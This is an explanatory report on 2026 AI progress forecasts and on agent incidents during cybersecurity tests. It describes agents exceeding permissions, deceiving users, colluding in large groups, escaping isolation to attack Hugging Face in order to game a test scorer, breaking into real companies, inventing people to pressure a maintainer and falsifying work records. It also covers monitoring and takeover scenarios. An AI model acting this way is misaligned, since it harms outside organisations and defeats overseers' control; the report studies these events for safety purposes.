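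Suppose the first doubling of AI's capabilities after that takes six months. Five doublings would take about 18 months if each later one takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and about 49 months if each takes a quarter longer. Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, estimated a 30% chance of getting from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year, and a 60% chance within three years. The modellers acknowledge that many of the model's inputs are intuitive guesses.

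The AI Futures Project defines AGI as the third milestone, which in this model comes after AI has taken over AI research. Anyone who waited for AGI in this sense would get the warning only after progress had sped up.

### What a doubling time does to a date

The model's dates originally depended on METR's time horizons. METR gives AI agents software tasks, usually with six attempts at each, and measures or estimates how long each task takes a human expert. For each agent, it then fits a curve relating task length to success rate. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate.

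If the horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every d months, it reaches H after

t = d × log₂(H / H₀)

months. At the start of 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 400 times as long, so AI needed another 8.6 doublings to manage tasks that take an expert a year. METR's data supported at least two values for d. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, but in 2025 alone it doubled about every three and a half.

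| | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon at the end of 2026 | 16 hours | 54 hours |
| Horizon reaches 2,000 hours | January 2031 | July 2028 |

The forecast therefore moves by two and a half years depending on whether we use seven years of data or only the last year. It also depends on H. Daniel Kokotajlo first assumed that an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, and later reduced this to one year. Tripling H adds 1.6 doublings, which take 11 months at the slower rate and five and a half months at the faster one.

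There may be no correct value of H. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, describes a test with 10,000 easy word problems. It would take one person about 83 hours, but it consists of 10,000 separate tasks of 30 seconds each. Large software projects are a bit like this, because teams can divide them into pieces. If AI agents can divide up work as well as people can, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts that dividing up the work will fully succeed, but thinks it might work for a surprisingly large class of projects, in which case the dates in the table would be too late.

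Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. This speedup is closer to the capability they want to forecast, though outsiders can't easily measure it.

### How the forecasts moved

Cotra's own forecast for 2026 was out of date within weeks. On 14 January she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. In February METR tested Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. After correcting a bug, METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because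 METR had only 19 tasks longer than eight hours and had timed people on only five of them. But Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those 19 tasks at least once.

Cotra then guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. She thought she had erred by relying on a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, based on the long-run trend, when the trend for 2025 alone pointed to 54 hours. She put the chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026 at about 10%. She still thought this would be very hard to achieve, but for the first time she saw no solid trend that ruled it out.

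The AI Futures Project has revised its dates in both directions. The model it used for AI 2027 had given medians of 2027 to 2028 for AI that could take over coding, while the model that replaced it gave 2032. Forecasters at the project adjust the model's output using their own judgement, and their medians moved as follows:

| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
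| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo's |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The modellers moved their dates later at the start of the year largely because they now expected AI to help less before it could do all the coding. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave several reasons in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* for returning to earlier dates. METR had published a better set of tasks, new models had kept up the fast trend, and Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the doubling time from five and a half months to four. He had also reduced the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, which was a new judgement about how far AI had to go rather than a measurement of how fast it was improving.

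The shift between January and November is larger than it looks, because the later forecasts are for a harder milestone. In November, Lifland and colleagues assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI down. An effective agreement to slow it could therefore make their dates wrong without showing that they had misjudged the technology. Even so, a median that moves by four years or more in ten months is a poor basis for a long-term plan.

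### What METR found inside Anthropic

The revision in November followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

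The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

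METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year. Lifland and colleagues calculated that if METR was right, AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

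Doubling the overall pace requires AI to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two, and Cotra explains why. AI improves through both computing power and better algorithms. If computing power grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast as before for overall progress to double. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need computing power. Cotra uses a simple model in which the two inputs are equally important:

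pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

If AI adds labour but no computing power, labour has to grow by the square of the increase in pace, so doubling or tripling the pace takes about four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raised the estimate to about ten times because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is surprisingly close, although people are not always good at judging how much a tool helps them.

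Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR on the most important points. They have some reason to, since METR took no payment from Anthropic and found a larger speed-up than its own staff had expected. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known forecaster of AI progress, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

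### A second curve, from OpenAI

OpenAI soon published a different kind of evidence in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives figures for the company's pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss is the average of −log p over text the model hasn't seen, where p is the probability the model gave to what came next, so a lower loss means better predictions.

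Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) compared 13 OpenAI models on text from the company's own code in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. In natural logarithms, a fall of 0.156 means the model gives the text that comes next about 17% more probability on average, compared with 2% for a fall of 0.022.

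AI may not have caused this jump. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then put all the research from those years into a single model around March 2026, just when the curve bends. A backlog like this would produce a steep fall even if people had done all the research. The argument is plausible. If it is right, the fall will slow once the backlog runs out, so the next few models should help settle the question. Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape may be an artefact of the measurement, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

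Pretraining loss also misses much of what makes a model capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. Conversely, OpenAI's loss has broken from its trend while two broader capability indices have not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's proposed explanation, which it presents only as a hypothesis, is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

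Pachocki wants AI companies to use loss as a safety limit. Each company would promise not to train a model below a certain loss until the company could understand and monitor AI well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's curve, but warned that companies might rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, or use the wait to find better ways to train.

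The proposal's clear advantage over most capability milestones is that it compares AI's progress with people's ability to oversee it. But we can't tell from a model's loss what it can do. Nobody can know where to set the limit without knowing the loss at which AI becomes able to evade monitoring.

### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic already had a threshold for faster progress in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes *or expects* overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and when AI is a plausible cause.

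Anthropic publicly reported in August that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. It was less certain in a private version of the report. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR used figures from the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator. In early November, the company said in its S-1, the filing required before it could sell shares, that it might meet the threshold imminently. In an amended S-1 on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on expected progress rather than observations of current models. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra thought that Anthropic already seemed to have crossed it.

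The words "or expects" helped because, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, observation alone couldn't settle whether progress had doubled. The company and outsiders might have argued about that for months, but the wording allowed them to agree that the threshold had been met even if they disagreed about the evidence. Acting on expectations also gives a company more time than waiting for a measurement would.

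But a threshold that includes expectations still requires forecasting. That is consistent with premise 4 of the argument for capability milestones, which was that people should forecast the right events, and a doubling in the pace of AI research is better defined than the arrival of AGI. However, the policy, at least as Cotra summarises it, doesn't specify how likely the doubling has to be or how soon. A company can say it has met the threshold if it expects the doubling within three months with 90% confidence, or if it thinks a doubling within two years is slightly more likely than not. A company that would rather not meet the threshold can say it doesn't expect the doubling yet.

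Anthropic could fairly easily improve this by publishing a probability and a date, such as a 70% chance that progress will be twice as fast by March 2027, and acting once the probability passed a level set in advance. Outsiders could then score the forecast that March, though they would still need access to the company's internal data, which METR had for only 11 weeks.

### Why the wait could be longer

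Ege Erdil expects a slower transition than the AI Futures Project does, with a median of 2040 for full automation. In Dwarkesh Patel's debate of 27 November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Even that chance within about two years would be alarming for anyone responsible for keeping AI under control.

Much of the disagreement about speed concerns whether extra research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. In Cotra's formula, ten times as much labour with the same computing power makes algorithms improve about 3.2 times (√10) as fast. In the extreme case where every idea needs a large experiment and the company's chips are already fully used, extra labour wouldn't speed up progress at all, because the additional ideas would have to wait to be tested. METR's finding counts against this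 extreme case, but it doesn't show how far progress can accelerate before computing power becomes the main limit.

AI also still has trouble with research taste. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's tests with longer and more open-ended tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). One task was to design new tests of AI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If taste improves much more slowly than coding, the AI Futures Project's second milestone could come years after the first.

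Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that forecasters extrapolate from results on tests that bear little resemblance to real work. OpenAI and Google have published data on the tasks their own staff give to AI. The time horizon, meaning the length of task that AI can complete with 80% success, was 33 times as long when estimated from benchmarks as in OpenAI's internal data, and 41 times as long as in Google's.

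The objection is important, but a constant gap would delay the date less than these numbers suggest. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take about 18 months if the horizon doubles every three and a half months, or nearly three years if real-world horizons double only every seven. The growth rate on real work therefore matters more than the size of today's gap. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Four months is a short period, but if companies published the same figure every quarter, it would be a useful check on the faster forecasts.

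### Speed without loss of control

Fully automating AI research would not necessarily lead to loss of control. A company could automate its research with systems that do what their overseers want, as happens in the more hopeful ending of AI 2027. METR made a related distinction in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of July 2026 were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

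Faster research could even make control easier. If AI speeds up work on monitoring and alignment as much as everything else, people might keep the same margin of safety despite having less time. But companies can score a coding system automatically, while nobody has an equally good test of whether a monitoring method would catch a system trying to deceive it. AI has so far improved most on tasks that are easy to check, so it may help capability research more than safety research. Companies can offset this by giving a larger share of their AI labour to safety.

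Control could also be lost before AI research is automated. AI could become good enough at hacking to escape its overseers while people were still doing most of the research, and human researchers could eventually build an uncontrollable system without much help from AI. Passive loss of control could begin outside AI research, in banks, courts and ministries. But if research speeds up sharply first, these developments will probably come sooner too.

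This makes the automation of AI research a good milestone for deciding how urgently to prepare. It is less useful for estimating whether control will be lost, because that also depends on propensity and safeguards. Even an uncertain forecast can help a government decide how urgently to act. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, a government that started work in December 2026 would have at most about a year before AI could replace the best human researchers. That is enough time to require companies to report their internal measurements, but probably too little to negotiate a treaty.

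## METR's 2026 risk assessment and the agent incidents that followed

In May 2026 METR reported that AI agents inside the leading companies could plausibly start operating without permission, though not in a way that would survive a serious effort to stop them. It expected this to change within months. Events have already tested that forecast. By early August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and a British government institute had all disclosed that agents under test had acted against real outsiders. METR based its conclusion on what agents could do, how they behaved and how well companies supervised them, not on whether any of them counted as AGI.

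### What METR examined

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The companies also shared unpublished information about what these models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was progressing. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra led the work, according to Wiblin. They assessed each company as a whole rather than a single model at its release, because agents may be doing important work inside a company long before the public sees them.

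METR mainly assessed whether agents could start a *rogue deployment*, which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. For example, an agent that a company asks to speed up a program might start ten copies of itself on idle machines without telling anyone. The copies may do little harm if they disappear when an engineer restarts the machines, but if they could survive a determined search by the whole security team, people would have lost control of them in something close to the strict sense.

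The companies had some influence over what METR published. They could redact unpublished details about themselves, and at any point before approving such details, they could leave the project without anyone outside knowing. METR also admits that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solid nor very relevant. But no company could veto the report, and METR stands by its conclusions. Any bias from these arrangements probably made the report more reassuring, which is a reason to take its warnings seriously.

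### Means, motive and opportunity

METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity, which closely match the International AI Safety Report's three conditions of capability, propensity and deployment.

To judge whether agents had the means for a hidden deployment, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, such as hacking METR's infrastructure and working out how to imitate sunlight. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), when success was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent, all of which a hidden deployment would need.

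METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power. An agent might therefore start a rogue deployment to finish a task, but there was little sign that one would do so to seize control.

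On opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitoring caught many cases of harmful behaviour but varied in quality and had weaknesses. The most advanced models still had to reason in words to do hard tasks, which was reassuring because people or other AI systems could read that reasoning.

METR concluded that agents "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments", but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust "in the coming months". Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter article on the report, says METR also pointed to the risk of collusion between AI systems.

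### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious incident had already begun when METR published its report on 19 May. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was training several research models it didn't plan to release. Many of the agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. On 12 May, one of them left a note asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May, an agent had reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled the next stage didn't understand its significance.

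In early July, the agents' activity overloaded an internal service. OpenAI's security team rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the agents' messages. The company also restarted its cybersecurity tests. On 8 July, the day OpenAI finished rebuilding, agents re-established contact with one another.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an AI system has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Cotra, one of the outside investigators, reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another formed large teams, and that 700 of them worked together to attack Hugging Face. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

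From 11 July, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one. They obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. Over the following week, they also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its systems, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first statement. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company connected its agents to the attack the next day. The alarm came 68 days after the first note between agents and eight days after the agents first ran code at Hugging Face.

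People then regained control fairly quickly. OpenAI stopped the tests, locked away the model mainly responsible and paused some training. It found no effect on its customers' data or products. Some of the loss was permanent, though, because a company that replaces its stolen passwords still can't take back private data that someone has already copied.

### Incidents at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic searched its own records in response to OpenAI's statement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The tests came from a contractor, Irregular. Claude's instructions stated that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it online.

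In the first incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed before the hosting site removed it about an hour later. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into the company's network. In the third, an internal research model broke into another company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

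Anthropic found these incidents on 24 July, although the earliest of them had happened in April. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. In a fuller assessment, Anthropic (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed and which it found only in August. It also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had deleted records. Anthropic then screened about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

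In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complains that nothing in the company's answers suggests its own systems would have caught these incidents. The complaint seems fair. Anthropic deserves credit for looking, but it looked because another company had made a disclosure, and by then the January incident was about six months old.

Meta's incident came from the same mistake at Irregular. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi, Sultan and Dey, Reuters) reports that a Meta model exploited a security flaw in an outside service. The Information, a technology news site, had reported that the model altered another company's internal systems. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta promised a full account once it had the facts. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security firm, told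 Osmonbekov she was surprised that the companies took so long to detect the activity and weren't monitoring their agents in real time.

### The British study: 10 runs and 19 actions

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge, for a total of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of these runs. Ten is therefore the number of runs, not the number of actions, of which there were 19. The institute's figures imply this breakdown:

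| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **122** | **10** | **19** |

In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. The institute's first alert came on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and it stopped every run within an hour. It has found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases the agents came close to succeeding, and whether they did depended on human vigilance.

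We can't conclude that AI agents misbehave 8% of the time, because the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public instructions that later agents found and used, and most of the actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent.

The measured rate depends heavily on the test. Anthropic counted break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The institute's rate was nearly 2,000 times as high, at ten out of 122, or about one in 12, but it included a wider range of actions, some of them failed, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. Neither would help much in predicting how often agents will do such things in ordinary use, with their usual safeguards on.

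### Capability, cheating or a badly built test

The simplest explanation is that AI had become more capable. OpenAI says its models are now powerful, persistent and collaborative enough to find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems unless safeguards prevent it. Its agents found flaws that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face knew about. But the Claude models used basic techniques, and Irregular told Reuters that Meta's incident involved no "sophisticated cyber action". Persistence may have mattered more than skill in those cases. The Claude runs each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and a model that gave up after half an hour would probably have done much less damage.

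Capability doesn't explain why the agents attacked anyone. OpenAI's answer is that they were trying to cheat. Before the incident, none of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to come up:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Cotra and her fellow investigators found that the agents had already worked out a way to get the answer to any task, although OpenAI at first thought that they were after the answers. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to check whether they had obtained the answer properly. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

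Training may have taught the agents to behave this way. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on 80 tasks that AI could cheat on. In simulations, the model then attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own scoring, while the same model without this training didn't misbehave to the same degree. This is the best evidence that rewarding cheating can cause such behaviour, though the researchers deliberately used a large amount of this training and the attacks were simulated.

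The third explanation is that people built the tests badly. Anthropic initially favoured it, calling the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". If Irregular had blocked internet access, the Claude and Meta models could not have reached anyone. At OpenAI, internet access was meant to be blocked, but the company wasn't running its usual safeguards. In later tests, its models were more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they had the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses.

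Anthropic had accepted Claude's written statements that the systems it was attacking were simulated, but now thinks it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes this behaviour to recklessness in pursuit of a task and to biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. The UK institute's evidence also suggests that the tests alone were not to blame. Some of its agents wrongly concluded that their task had no legitimate solution because of an error in the set-up, but others misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

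Bad set-ups therefore explain how the Claude and Meta models reached real companies, but not why some models kept going after signs that the companies were real. A readiness to cheat or take risks better explains why they continued. Only the attack on Hugging Face clearly required capabilities that would have been remarkable a year earlier.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The propensity for harmful action can evidently fall while AI improves, and a forecaster who tracked capability alone would have missed this important change. The number of incidents may still rise if risky runs become more common, since 100 runs at 80% would produce 80 harmful actions and 300 runs at 30% would produce 90.

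Some writers dislike how people describe these events. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls the behavior "genie behavior", which suggests a system that grants a wish in a way the wisher never intended. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) objects that "rogue" treats software as a person and obscures the real issues. That is a reasonable complaint about headlines, and the agents were pursuing tasks that people had given them. But having control means being able to direct and stop the agents, and OpenAI didn't know for some weeks that there was anything to stop.

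### How well METR's assessment held up

Three of the four companies that METR studied disclosed incidents within three months of its report. Only OpenAI's looked much like a rogue deployment, because the Claude incidents each involved a single agent working on its assigned task, and Meta's involved one model that a tester had mistakenly put online. METR's judgements fit what happened at OpenAI rather well:

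| | METR's judgement, February to March | What happened at OpenAI, May to July |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Strong at technical work with checkable results, weak at stealth | Agents found unknown flaws but made little effort to hide from human investigators |
| Motive | Deception and overreach to finish hard tasks, but no known bid for lasting power | Agents attacked an outside company to cheat on a test |
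| Opportunity | Monitoring useful but uneven | OpenAI's monitors of AI reasoning weren't running on these tests |
| Robustness | Unable to survive a high-priority shutdown | OpenAI began stopping the agents on the day of the alert |

METR was also right to specify a *high-priority* effort. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the overloaded service without understanding what had caused the problem, and the agents were soon communicating with one another again. They lost their access only once the company understood the cause.

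But most of this confirms METR's description of AI in early 2026, not its prediction. METR predicted that rogue deployments would become more *robust*, and the July attack hardly tested that prediction because the agents weren't trying to outlast a human search. Cotra thinks they could easily have been sneakier if they had been trying to fool people rather than the scorer. METR also gave no probability, and "substantially" and "the coming months" are too vague to judge the prediction by.

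Claude's January incident happened before METR's assessment began, but nobody knew about it until August. If METR had known, it could have cited an actual break-in at an outside organisation. Any risk assessment of this kind is limited by what companies know about their own agents' actions.

Cotra had co-led the assessment, but the attack still surprised her. She hadn't expected so many agents, such extensive communication, agents that would give up on their own tasks to help the group, or attempts to falsify records of their own work. A list of capabilities and propensities had suggested that something like this could happen, but not that 700 agents would do it together. METR's reported warning about collusion came closest to predicting this.

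The independent evidence also has gaps. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, confirms that OpenAI set this period. Outsiders therefore depend on OpenAI's account of May and June, when the agents began to communicate, and of most of the week in which they moved back into OpenAI's own network.

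METR's warning left little time to act. The agents got into Hugging Face 53 days after METR published its report, and nearly four months after the end of the period it covered. OpenAI had taken part in the assessment but was still running dangerous tests without its best monitoring. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It already had such monitors on much of its other work, so it could probably have prevented the attack without new research.

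### Control lost before anyone agreed on AGI

The attack on Hugging Face came about two months before the claims about GPT-6 Astra, and Claude's January incident came even before Jensen Huang's first announcement of AGI, in March. People therefore partly lost control of AI agents when there was no agreement that AGI had arrived.

Somebody who thinks Astra is AGI could reply that two months is a small gap, and an accurate forecast of AGI would have been warning enough. But the models involved weren't Astra, and hardly anyone was calling them AGI in July, so a security team that waited for a model to be called AGI would have acted too late.

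The incidents don't show that people are about to lose control of AI permanently. Companies regained control each time, the damage was far below anything that Stix and colleagues would call bounded loss of control, and every case came from cybersecurity tests in which the usual safeguards were reduced or missing. OpenAI still calls its own case a "warning shot". Cotra goes further, saying it feels more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. There is no scale for measuring that distance, but she describes how a takeover could happen. A hidden group of agents inside an AI company could recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it, while the company hands over more of its work.

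A few incidents also can't validate METR's way of forecasting. Suppose its method had implied an 80% chance of a serious agent incident by August, while a simple guess that things would get worse implied 60%. After such an incident, someone who had started with even odds on which was the better guide should give METR's method a 57% chance, since 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 0.57. Separating the two would take many more forecasts, including some that no serious incident would occur.

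METR planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026, and could make it easier to score by attaching probabilities and dates. At the end of August, Cotra expected agents to be able to set up a covert, persistent rogue deployment by around the end of February 2027. That will be hard to check, because a company that finds no such deployment may have one that is well hidden. METR would have to rely on tests of what agents can do, and Kinniment and colleagues reported in November that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.
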